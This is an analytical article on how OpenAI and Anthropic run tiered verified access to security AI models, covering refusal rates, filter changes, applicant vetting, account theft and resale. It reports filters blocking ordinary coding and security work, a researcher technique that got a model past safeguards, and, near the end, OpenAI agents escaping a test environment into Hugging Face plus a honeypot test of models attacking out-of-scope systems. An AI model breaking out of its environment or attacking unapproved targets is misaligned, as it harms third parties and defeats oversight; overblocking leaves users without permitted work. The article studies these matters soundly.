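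Individuals can apply for both Daybreak tiers, but Anthropic admits them only to Defense Access. So an independent researcher who develops exploits could apply for Daybreak Red but not for Anthropic's Red Team Access.

OpenAI's closest equivalent to Anthropic's list of universal bans is its May list of activities that the safeguards would still block. That list does not fully fit the permissive models. In OpenAI's own demonstration that month, GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared an attack on a live address, though according to its output it tried the attack only on a local test server. Running the attack on the live address would be a break-in unless the owner had permitted it. The clearest limit in Red is therefore legal, because customers attest that their work is authorised and OpenAI restricts them to approved uses. Some technical limits also remain, since OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Cyber covered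 both detecting misuse and blocking high-risk activity.

Google's approach looks closer to Blue. Its Fairwind Program gives vetted defenders the frontier model Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails, as Shao reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm about AI-driven cyber* (2026). How much those defenders gain will depend on how often Argon refuses on its own. OpenAI has measured this for GPT-5.6 Sol.

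### The completion-rate test

OpenAI's completion figures come from an internal test it calls the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The test includes requests to combine several exploits into one attack, bypass authentication, and gain higher privileges on a system.

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Default safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
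| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

A filter can change the result only for requests that the model would otherwise answer, and without filters Sol completed only about two in every 100 requests. If Sol behaved the same way with and without filters, the filters stopped about a quarter of the requests it would have completed (0.5 out of 2.0 per 100).

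I would not put much weight on that quarter.

OpenAI did not say how many requests the test included. If there were 200, the default and Blue would differ by a single request.

The filters may have flagged many of the requests that Sol also declined. The score is the same whether one safeguard stops a request or both do, so the small step doesn't show that the filters miss most attacks. To measure the filters separately, OpenAI would have to put them around a model that seldom refuses, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, and count the requests they block. The result would help judge what happens when someone tricks Sol into dropping its refusals, because the filters would then be the main obstacle left.

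The much larger step, from 2.0% to 95.0%, comes mostly from training. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on Sol and trained it to refuse less. The improvement over GPT-5.5-Cyber is harder to attribute because that model has an older base. One of OpenAI's published examples asks for a tool to extract protected browser data from a Mac. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of Sol declined. Even with the filters on, Sol generated the refusal itself, which fits the overall result.

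In this test, a request counts as completed if the model responds to it, so a model could score 95% with exploits that fail. A high score is also desirable only if the requests should have been answered, and OpenAI chose the requests itself. It did not explain whether the 5% of requests that GPT-5.6-Cyber left uncompleted were mistakes or sensible limits.

Sol's 2.0% could also understate what Blue access allows. In the same post, OpenAI reported that Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench under the standard step limit. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into a full exploit. So the general model will sometimes do advanced offensive work well when the task is a defined exercise in an isolated environment. The completion test seems to use blunter requests, and Sol may be reacting to their framing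 as much as to the skill involved.

A similar test is missing for code review, malware analysis and incident response, the tasks OpenAI recommends Blue for. Most applicants would learn more from completion rates for those tasks, with and without the filters, than from the figures in the table.

### More permissive or more capable

A model that refuses less can score higher on a benchmark without being more capable, because a refusal usually counts as a failure. During 2026, OpenAI's security models have changed both in how often they refuse and in how capable they are, and the relative size of the two changes has varied between releases.

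The GPT-5.5-Cyber preview in May is the simplest case. OpenAI trained it mainly to refuse less, so approved customers got a model about as capable as GPT-5.5 that would carry out more requests.

The full version followed in June with better scores. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported 85.6% on the CyberGym benchmark, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. The gain was much larger on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, where the score rose from 25.95% to 39.5%. Writing exploits is the kind of task that a general model is most likely to refuse, so some of that gain may come from fewer refusals rather than greater skill.

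OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, released in August, to refuse less and to improve at certain specialised tasks, but its results were mixed. It beat Sol on ExploitGym and on an internal test of finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse than Sol on another internal test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also led on ExploitBench, though doubling the permitted number of steps narrowed the gap. A Red customer with many reports to write might have been better off using Sol for some of the work.

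Despite this mixed record, GPT-5.6-Cyber found serious problems in real software. OpenAI's researchers used it to find two previously unknown flaws in V8 that worked in combination, and Google fixed the vulnerability they reported. In the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system, they also found more than 400 flaws that could give an attacker higher privileges. But OpenAI did not report a matching search with Sol, so these results show that the specialised model is useful but not how much the specialisation helped.

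In November, GPT-6 Cyber brought a larger increase in ability. OpenAI built it on GPT-6 Astra and trained it to do authorised vulnerability research and to stay within the targets a researcher has approved. It rated the model Critical, the highest cybersecurity rating in its Preparedness Framework for classifying dangerous capabilities. GPT-5.6-Cyber had been rated High (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*, 2026).

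A Critical rating means that a model with suitable tools and access can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI describes Astra this way in Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Astra reached the threshold first, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI was delaying its release as a result. The rise from High to Critical therefore reflects the new base model more than the extra security training.

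According to Shao, researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the severity of the browser flaws itself and has released fixes for many of them, so the Firefox figure doesn't rest on OpenAI's judgement alone.

OpenAI compared the Linux result with a July study in which researchers using GPT-5.6 Sol produced working exploits for less than a fifth as many flaws. Sol belongs to the previous generation, so the difference includes both the improvement from Sol to Astra and any gain from the specialised training. Searching the same code with Astra would separate the two effects.

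The best available comparison with Astra comes from Irregular, an AI security lab that tested both models. Riley reported that Irregular found them broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. That advantage matters because real vulnerability research often consists of such tasks. Still, OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks might suggest a larger difference than Irregular found. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's challenges.

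OpenAI is now extending early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue to more organisations and individual researchers. GPT-6 Cyber is going first to a select group of Red customers, then to the rest over the following weeks. If Irregular is right, the two tiers will offer models of fairly similar ability on shorter tasks, and the main difference will again be which requests each model refuses. Blue customers would then have a model rated Critical. If OpenAI removes Astra's filters as it did Sol's, Astra's trained refusals would be the main technical barrier to misuse.

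## Do ordinary users' safeguards stay strict?

Most customers will never apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, so they only encounter the default safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic argue that separate tiers let them keep those defaults conservative. But the defaults changed a good deal during 2026. Anthropic tightened its filters in April and June, then relaxed them in July, August, September and November. It also ran the CVP from April onwards.

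A default can be strict because it stops harmful requests, or only because it stops many requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its filters to block a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, so that they miss fewer harmful ones. If the filters get better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, Anthropic can shrink the margin without letting more harmful requests through.

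In a follow-up post, Anthropic sorted security requests into four groups. It wants Fable 5's filter to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual-use work, such as penetration testing, while allowing benign work, such as debugging and log analysis. The fourth group is low-risk dual-use work, which includes looking for flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic does not consider this group very worrying, but admits that the filter still blocks a large fraction of these requests.

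A developer can loosen a default in two ways, and Anthropic did both. It can shrink the margin, which mostly corrects mistakes, or it can change its policy to permit a kind of work that it used to block.

### Tighter in spring, looser from July

Anthropic introduced the filters and the CVP together. According to the security newsletter AppSec Santa, it released Opus 4.7 on April 16 with real-time classifiers for security requests, and the notice shown to blocked users linked to the CVP. This fits the idea that a strict default and an approved way around it depend on each other. But in its launch post, Anthropic gave another reason for the filters, which was to learn from them before releasing models like Mythos more broadly.

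The first such release was Fable 5, on June 9. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests, and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Most people don't use Claude for biology or security, so those who do probably triggered the safeguards far more often. At launch, Anthropic had chosen to block almost every biology query, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

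Three weeks later, Anthropic tightened the security filter again. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws, which led to the government order that took the model offline. Before bringing the model back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic warned that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Yet Anthropic's own tests supported Stamos's objection to the order by showing that many less capable models could find the same flaws. Ordinary users therefore get more false alarms so that Anthropic can block a technique that, by its own account, enabled only routine defensive work.

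Safeguards for ordinary users began to loosen in July. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same security filter as Fable, except that anyone could ask the model to look for flaws in source code. SecurityWeek reported that the company expected about 85% fewer interventions than on Fable 5. In August, Anthropic retrained Fable's biology filter, which then diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. The change most helped people asking everyday health and classroom questions, while the filter still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

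Fable 5.1 got the source-code exception on September 1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. In June, Anthropic's Dianne Penn had said in Dawn's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* that if a college student asked for help finding vulnerabilities in a piece of software, Fable 5 would refuse and Opus 4.8 would answer instead. By September, Fable itself could help the student, provided the student had the source code. Anthropic still blocks the search for flaws in compiled programs, which it considers a technique used more often by attackers.

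Opus users got stricter default safeguards with Opus 5.5. Anthropic said this was because the model was more capable, in the notice that interrupted van de Meer in late September. The company seems to set each model's default according to how much harm the model could do. For example, Fable 5.1 blocks more defensive coding than the less capable Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, so a customer can sometimes avoid the filters by choosing a weaker model.

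*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Security blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

If both claims are right, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. Suppose Fable 5.1 blocked 100 security requests and Fable 5.2, given the same traffic, blocked 40. If the newer filter still stops every harmful request that the older one stopped, at least 60 of the original 100 blocks stopped requests that Anthropic is now willing to allow. By the same reasoning, at least 85% of Fable 5's early biology blocks were unnecessary by the company's later standard. However, "robust" usually refers to how hard a filter is to trick, and a filter could be just as hard to trick as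 before while covering fewer kinds of request.

For September, Kelly, on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic's estimate of around 60% fewer security interventions per Claude Code session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Combined with November's 60% reduction, that would leave about 16% of the original security blocks (0.4 × 0.4). This figure is rough, because the September estimate covers one product and the November one covers three. Some of the fall may also just reverse the tightening in June.

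Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reported 85% fewer biology interventions at the September launch. This is probably August's improvement reported again rather than a further reduction.

Anthropic does have evidence that its default safeguards still stop harmful requests. Fable 5.1's classifiers got a perfect score on its test of harmful security requests. This is reassuring about ransomware, but the test is poorly suited to detecting a change of policy, because Anthropic decides which requests count as harmful. Once it permits a kind of work, letting those requests through presumably no longer counts as a miss. Still, Anthropic permits only a narrow range of offensive work. It said in October, after the source-code exception, that its public models block most security work.

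### People who stay on the default

In the spring, AppSec Santa's author was studying a worm that stole developers' credentials, and the new filters made Claude refuse to help explain the malicious code. The author applied to the CVP at noon, was approved by 3:27 that afternoon, asked the same question again and got a full technical breakdown.

This was close to a best case, because the author had published security research and could point to it. Anthropic's follow-up post on Fable 5 lists reverse engineering malware as benign work that the filter is not supposed to stop, so by that standard the author shouldn't have needed approval, though the author thought the original block was right. Malware analysis and incident response are on the benign list and also among the main uses of Defense Access, which suggests that the public filters still get in the way of work that Anthropic regards as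 safe.

Defenders who don't apply get the weaker fallback model, and Anthropic's tests give some idea of how much they lose. Anthropic's filters fired so consistently on its security evaluations that it expects Fable 5.1 to perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. One evaluation asks a model to find a flaw in open-source software and start building an attack on it. Opus 4.8 made at least some progress on 38.5% of targets, compared with 78.7% for Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so the safeguards account for the whole difference between them. The evaluation is partly offensive, though, and the loss on purely defensive work could be smaller.

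Security safeguards also hurt users who have no interest in security. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) cited a footnote to Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 because the security safeguards intervened on tasks unrelated to security. A programmer affected by this has no reason to join a verification programme for security professionals and probably wouldn't qualify, so only more accurate default safeguards would help.

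Other users had good reason to apply but could not. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page that describes the CVP before its October expansion, says the programme was unavailable to customers using Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Vertex AI. On Anthropic's own platform, only authorised administrators could see the option to apply. The company also expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake.

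Security professionals could apply to the CVP, but Anthropic answered other users' complaints with clearer notices or a less sensitive filter. When Fable 5 launched, the company downgraded some requests about developing frontier language models without telling the user. After a backlash, Fortune (2026) reported, it promised to show every such switch but kept the restriction. When Fable 5 returned in July, users complained that it had become less intelligent. paddo recounts that an outside benchmarking firm traced the problem to a classifier that was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Opus 5 later that month, and the article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* presented it as an answer to some of the complaints about Fable.

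### OpenAI's two tables

OpenAI's default also seems to have widened, though it is less clear in this case that anything but the description changed. OpenAI published a table of its three access levels on May 7, and by June its programme's help page had a revised version.

| Access | Intended uses in May | Intended uses in June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (default) | General, developer and knowledge work | Application security, including threat modelling, secure code review and patching; general defensive work |
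| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Most defensive work, including secure code review, triage of flaws, malware analysis and checking patches | Triage and validation of flaws, malware analysis, building detection tools, checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised red teaming, penetration testing, controlled validation | Authorised offensive testing, including exploit development and threat hunting |

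Secure code review moved from the verified tier to the default, but this may not have loosened the default's safeguards. OpenAI described them in the same words both times, as standard safeguards for general-purpose use. "Developer work" could also have included secure code review in May, since many programmers check their code for flaws as part of the job.

The June table doesn't seem to be an exact specification of what the filter allows. OpenAI lists threat hunting (searching one's own systems for intruders) as offensive testing in the table, but as defensive work elsewhere on the same page. OpenAI most likely wanted to tell customers that they didn't need approval for everyday security work and left the safeguards much as they were. It could also have adjusted the filter without renaming the model. Anyone who had saved a few hundred code-review requests in May and run them again in June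 could have found out whether the filter had changed.

In September, OpenAI reported that Astra refuses more inappropriate security requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports fewer unnecessary refusals of harmless ones. If both are true, the model has become better at telling the two apart. The overview gives no figure for the drop in unnecessary refusals, so it is hard to say how much difference an ordinary user would notice.

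OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a more conservative boundary, which covers a broader range of dual-use requests, to users flagged as potentially high-risk. Customers who have never applied for special access may therefore get different safeguards from one another. A security researcher whose legitimate work looks suspicious could get stricter safeguards than the default.

### Whether the tiers made the difference

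Anthropic's explanation of Fable 5's filters is the best evidence that tiered access reduces the pressure to loosen default safeguards. The company expected to block penetration testing, exploit development and similar work "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". In October it began allowing approved customers to do this work on its Mythos models, and Fable 5.2 still blocks it for everyone else. Without the CVP, Anthropic would have had to either refuse those professionals or loosen the filter for the public.

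The source-code exception is evidence that ordinary users' safeguards do not always stay strict. Anthropic unblocked source-code searches for all Opus 5 users in July, even though the CVP already covered vulnerability research. It would have had little need to change the default if the programme had met all the demand for that work. Anthropic said it wanted to help its coding customers write more secure code, and most of them are presumably not security professionals. Tiers plausibly reduce the pressure to unblock offensive work for everyone but do much less to reduce complaints from ordinary programmers.

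Biology offers a rough comparison. In August, Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by 85%, apparently before it had set up the trusted route to Fable's full abilities that it was still promising biologists. By September it had the Life Sciences Verification Program, and the next cut it reported was 40%. The first cut was always likely to be the largest because Fable 5 began by blocking nearly all biology, though a supporter of tiers might say the second was smaller because the programme had taken over some of the demand.

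No developer has run the same default safeguards with and without an access tier, and the models kept changing. Developers have reason to tighten a filter when a model becomes more capable, and can relax it when the filter becomes more accurate. KIberblick's *Fable 5.1 sucht Lücken, Astra wird eingehegt* (2026) points out that on the day Anthropic let Fable 5.1 search for flaws, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and narrowed access to it. Both companies had verified-access programmes, so having one evidently doesn't determine whether public safeguards tighten or loosen.

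Freely downloadable models give frustrated users an alternative, which may reduce complaints or may push developers to loosen safeguards before customers leave. They also directly affect Anthropic's policy for Fable 5. The company aimed to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but thought it beneficial to let it search for flaws that many of them can. Under that rule, the default safeguards should loosen as rival models improve, whether or not Anthropic offers a tier with fewer safeguards.

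Better data could distinguish between some of these explanations. A developer could keep a fixed set of requests, have outside experts label them, and run them against the default whenever it changes a model or a filter. If better filters explain the loosening, blocks on harmless requests should fall while blocks on harmful ones stay about the same. If a policy change explains it, one kind of request should go from mostly blocked to mostly allowed on a particular date. If that date comes soon after a downloadable model becomes able to do the same work, competition is a likely cause.

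Anthropic may already have records that could help test the tiers themselves, from the period when the CVP was available on its own platform but not on Bedrock or Vertex. If the filters were the same in all three places, the company could compare how often blocked customers complained, changed models or left. It could also count how many legitimate users applied after a block and how many gave up. Fewer complaints where customers could apply would suggest that the programme reduces pressure to loosen the default filter, provided the customers were otherwise similar. To learn whether Anthropic would have loosened the default without the programme, outsiders would need to know the company's internal reasons for each change to the filter.

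## Does the looser access stay with the people who were checked?

An attacker who wants looser safeguards could pass the developer's checks, steal an account from someone who has passed them, or become a customer of an approved company. As the hypothetical filter example showed, the case for tiers depends heavily on keeping such people out. A less restricted model may also attack the wrong system while working for an honest user, which identity checks can't prevent.

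### An applicant at Anthropic

A hypothetical freelance researcher looks for software flaws and later starts a small penetration-testing firm. While working alone, the researcher can apply only for Defense Access. Anthropic asks for a physical government ID such as a passport, sometimes a live selfie, and a description of the work. Applicants also formally declare that they use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use the model, and it works for anyone who copies it.

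This tier doesn't require proof of past work, so someone with a genuine passport and a plausible account of their job might well get in. The check still has some value, because an attacker whose passport Anthropic has seen has more to lose if monitoring catches them.

Approval can come faster than the two-day target. In September, under the older single-level programme, van de Meer passed an identity check and had access the same day.

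Red Team Access would be harder for the researcher's new firm to get. The firm would have to supply its legal name, address and registration number, and show that it does this work. One recognised credential is enough, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for a flaw in the public CVE catalogue. Firms without one need the longer set of documents described earlier. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with a third party, so it usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

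The firm must also attest that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and limits outbound network connections. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Its list for testing firms doesn't include this, perhaps because a firm's contract with its client normally includes that permission.

The target for Red Team decisions is two weeks, but reviews currently take longer because of high demand. While it waits, a firm can use Defense Access if it qualifies. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days. This helps honest applicants who sent the wrong document, but also lets dishonest ones return with better documents.

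Red Team Access is limited to 75 seats and Specialized Access to 25, including every administrator, and the firm can add only members of the team named in its application. If it exceeds the seat limit, all its workspaces lose the looser access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic verifies the organisation and the person who applies, so it seems to rely on the firm's own background checks for up to 74 other people.

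### The same applicant at OpenAI

OpenAI checks individuals' identities through Persona, a verification company. The checks include a government ID and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Applicants also need a paid plan and a physical security key, and must be at least 18.

OpenAI describes its criteria more loosely than Anthropic does. In June, OpenAI said it considered identity, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. Honest applicants may struggle to prepare for such broad criteria, but impostors also have less to go on when preparing false answers. Daybreak Red requires an approval separate from Blue's, and GPT-6 Cyber requires another in addition to Red's.

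The contract matters more when the researcher applies as a firm. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, the firm guarantees that its application is accurate and promises to report material changes. It may give access only to staff with a valid need, and it is responsible for everything done with its credentials. It must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects unauthorised use. If a breach of the terms harms someone else, the firm covers OpenAI's resulting costs, and the usual cap on its liability does not apply.

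An established company has good reason to take these promises seriously. A shell company set up to obtain the model has no assets to lose and can sign anything. The terms therefore do more to make honest customers careful than to keep dishonest ones out. OpenAI acknowledges on the application page that its checks cannot prevent all misuse.

OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and unlike Anthropic, it does not need a policy violation to do so.

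### An invented screening example

A check that seems strict can still go wrong. In an invented example, 10,050 people apply and 50 of them intend misuse. The checks reject 90% of the misusers and 5% of the honest applicants.

| | Honest | Intend misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 10,000 | 50 |
| Refused | 500 | 45 |
| Approved | 9,500 | 5 |

Five misusers get in. Of the 545 people refused, 500 are honest, or about 92%. Misusers are so rare among the applicants that refusing even a small share of the honest ones produces far more refusals than refusing most of the misusers.

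If thieves take over 0.1% of the 9,505 approved accounts in a year, that adds about ten hostile users, twice as many as got through the checks.

If the developer responded with stricter vetting that rejected 98% of misusers and 20% of honest applicants, it would admit only one misuser but refuse 2,000 honest people. That would stop four more misusers than before, but turn away 1,500 more honest applicants. Cutting the theft rate by 90% would instead remove eight or nine hostile users, and honest users would mainly have to buy a security key and put up with a slower login. This is probably a large part of why both companies have tightened their login rules.

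Counting accounts may overstate the harm from theft. If owners notice stolen accounts within a week, ten thefts would give attackers up to 70 days of use in total. Five account holders who misuse their own access undetected for a year would have 1,825 days. Good login rules do little to stop those five, so the developer also needs monitoring that can find them.

The example also treats each account as one person. If every seat in an organisation had the same 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, a Red Team customer with 75 seats would have about a 7% chance of losing at least one. With 25 seats the chance would be about 2.5%, which is one argument for a smaller seat limit on the most sensitive tier.

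Neither company's help page gives the real numbers of misusers or stolen accounts.

### Tighter login rules

OpenAI first told individual members that from September 1 they would need a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential that stays on a physical device. It repeated that date in August, but its later help page lists October 1 as the deadline for existing members. According to Biometric Update, the identity check connects a real person to an account at the start, and the passkey protects that account at every later login. An attacker who tricks the owner into revealing a password still doesn't have the passkey.

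OpenAI says Daybreak requires a passkey that nobody can copy or synchronise to another device, so one saved on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify. A member who removes their only qualifying key can lose approval and must then repeat the identity check, with no guarantee of getting back in. Account recovery includes a 48-hour wait that support staff can't bypass, and a member who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. An easier recovery process would help researchers who lose their keys, but a thief could also exploit it.

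OpenAI requires Daybreak Red organisations to use single sign-on, where staff log in through their employer's system, and to enforce multi-factor authentication there. Much of the security therefore depends on the employer's IT department, which could protect accounts better than an individual would, or much worse.

By default, OpenAI also accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks, as Riley reported. A stolen key would not work from outside those networks, but an intruder already inside the customer's network might still be able to use it.

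Someone who steals a Blue account currently gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but still faces the standard safeguards on Astra, which is rated Critical. OpenAI is working to reduce refusals on Astra for Blue users, and a stolen account would then give looser access to that model too.

From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant authentication for Defense Access and stop accepting long-lived API keys. Defense Access users can currently have keys that last up to seven days. A thief who copies a seven-day key at a random point in its life has about three and a half days on average to use it, which is long enough to do harm. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity and receives temporary credentials.

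The instructions for the higher tiers don't quite match. Applicants attest that they replace API keys at least every seven days, but the set-up steps for Anthropic's developer console require API keys to be turned off for Red Team and Specialized Access. The stricter rule presumably applies in the console, since a workspace stays inactive until it meets the requirements.

### Watching approved users

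CVP members must let Anthropic keep their data. This rule dates from the earlier single-level programme, when Anthropic told API customers with zero data retention to set up a separate workspace where it could store records.

The system also uses human reviewers to check automated safety flags. Anthropic limits the CVP on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, because Bedrock does not yet support this review. However, organisations that already have a data retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the CVP internally with zero data retention. Anthropic presumably trusts these customers more than most, but it also has fewer records to consult if one of their employees misuses the access.

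Joining Daybreak neither grants nor removes zero data retention, which OpenAI decides separately. To use GPT-6 Cyber under zero data retention, a customer must first set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. The name suggests a way to check requests without storing them in the usual way. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, it said it was still working on improved monitoring, to follow in the coming weeks.

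Even with complete records, a developer can't tell whether a customer had permission to test a system, because that permission is usually given in a contract the developer has never seen.

A developer could ask each customer for a list of the systems it is authorized to test, then flag any request that names a system not on the list. Anthropic asks applicants to describe their work, but its checklist doesn't include such a list. Testing firms would find the list a nuisance to maintain because their clients change all the time. It would also be valuable to attackers, since it would show which companies were about to look for weaknesses. But for an in-house team that tests only its employer's network, a list seems practical and would make monitoring much more useful.

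OpenAI's reporting rule may help when a rogue employee or a thief misuses the access, since the customer may notice before OpenAI does, but it won't help when the customer is the one misusing it.

### Mistakes in verification

A security researcher wrote on OpenAI's community forum that Anthropic had approved them for the CVP instantly, while OpenAI's programme had repeatedly turned them away even though Persona had accepted their identity (*"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*). OpenAI approved a colleague on the same team after a few attempts on different devices, the researcher said.

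It's unclear whether OpenAI rejected this researcher or its software failed. The researcher suspected a bug, possibly caused by their having first applied as an organisation by mistake. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that the programme did not allow retries or appeals. According to the current help page, applicants can now try again if the system offers them another attempt, but support staff still can't reveal what the checks found.

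One reason for this secrecy is that an impostor could use a detailed explanation to do better next time. But it leaves honest applicants guessing and makes errors harder for OpenAI to discover. A single forum thread is little evidence of how common such cases are.

OpenAI has admitted to a different error, a technical fault in its verification process. It corrected the fault, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts, and asked their owners to apply again. It apologised and said the fault was its own, but didn't say what had gone wrong or how many accounts were affected. The decision to remove access and review people again suggests that some members had got in without completing a proper check. Most of them may have been legitimate, but for some period OpenAI probably couldn't be sure that everyone with Blue access had met its requirements.

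If that reading is right, the fault let in people who should have been stopped. In the forum case, someone who should have qualified was kept out, if the researcher's account is accurate. Tightening the rules would reduce the first kind of mistake but probably increase the second, while fixing the software could reduce both.

### Customers of approved customers

Both companies began by reserving looser access for a customer's own staff and then let it reach further.

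| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| June | OpenAI's help page bars resale, embedding in products, and any use by outside customers |
| June and August | OpenAI's partner schemes let selected firms build its security models into their products and services |
| August | Anthropic makes Mythos 5 available through security partners' products and through its own scanning tool |
| October | Anthropic opens separate applications for managed services and some defensive products |

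In its June help page, OpenAI said approved customers should use a workspace reserved for internal security work and could not extend the access to "third-party customers, external users, customer-facing workflows, or downstream product traffic". The partner schemes allowed some firms to do much of what the page prohibited. By August, the partners included security companies such as Palo Alto Networks and consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG, which can use the models in client projects. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page now invites security companies to apply to build the models into what they sell.

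The participant addendum makes the change look less like a contradiction. It forbids customers to share or sell the capabilities without OpenAI's "express prior written consent", so partners with that consent can do so. But someone who read only the June page would have thought a much narrower group could benefit from the looser models.

Anthropic took a similar step in August. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 would reach defenders through partners' products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that customers on its Enterprise plans could also use the model in Claude Security, a tool that scans their code and suggests repairs. The CVP covered only Opus and Sonnet models at that point, so a company could benefit from Mythos 5 in a finished product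 before its security staff could apply for direct access through the CVP.

In October, Anthropic set rules for managed services and "constrained products," the two arrangements described earlier in which clients never prompt the model. Each service or product needs its own approval, with a named security contact and sign-off from a company officer. Anthropic requires data retention for constrained products and accepts them only under Defense Access. It can remove a firm that serves customers without approval.

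How much these limits matter depends on who checks the final customer. In the screening example, about one applicant in 200 intended misuse. If a partner had 1,000 customers from the same population and didn't check them, about five would intend misuse. That is as many as got through the developer's entire screening process, and all five would be using one approved company's access.

These customers could do less with the model than a verified user could, because they can reach only what the product offers. A firm that sells a monitoring service might use Claude to study alerts on the client's own network, which would be of little use to an attacker. A code scanner is riskier, because someone could submit another organisation's code and receive a list of its weaknesses without seeing the model's raw output. The seller could reduce this risk by asking customers to prove that they control the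 code, but anyone can get open-source code, and many honest people scan code they didn't write.

Managed services depend more on the judgement of the firm's staff. A tester who reviews every result can notice when a client asks for an attack on a system it doesn't own. But the developer has vetted the tester and not the client, so the quality of client checks will vary from firm to firm.

Anthropic has another route that avoids this problem. A company that uses Claude through someone else's platform can ask for an enrolment link and apply directly to Anthropic for Defense Access or Red Team Access, so Anthropic still checks the customer. This takes more work than approving one partner and accepting its customers, but it seems better for offensive work, where the direct user has so much control over what the model does.

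### When the model goes outside its target

Even if every approved user is honest and every account is secure, a model that works for hours with little supervision could attack something its user never meant it to touch. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face, but acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from both misuse and misalignment.

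OpenAI based a test called ExploitGym Honeypot on that incident. The model gets a difficult assignment in an environment whose supporting services OpenAI has deliberately made easy to break into. Attacking any of them counts as a violation, even if it would help the model finish. Riley reported the results for models that had no safety instructions.

| Model | Runs with a violation | Runs without one |
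|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 5.51% | 94.49% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 0.07% | 99.93% |

The violation rate fell by a factor of almost 80. If each run were independent, a team using GPT-5.6-Cyber on tasks like these would have an even chance of at least one violation after about 12 runs. With GPT-6 Cyber it would take about 1,000. Customers may run agents thousands of times, so even the lower rate would produce some violations if ordinary work involved as many easy targets as the test. It probably involves fewer, because OpenAI put the test's easy targets there on purpose, but real networks do contain many badly protected systems, and a violation there could harm a stranger.

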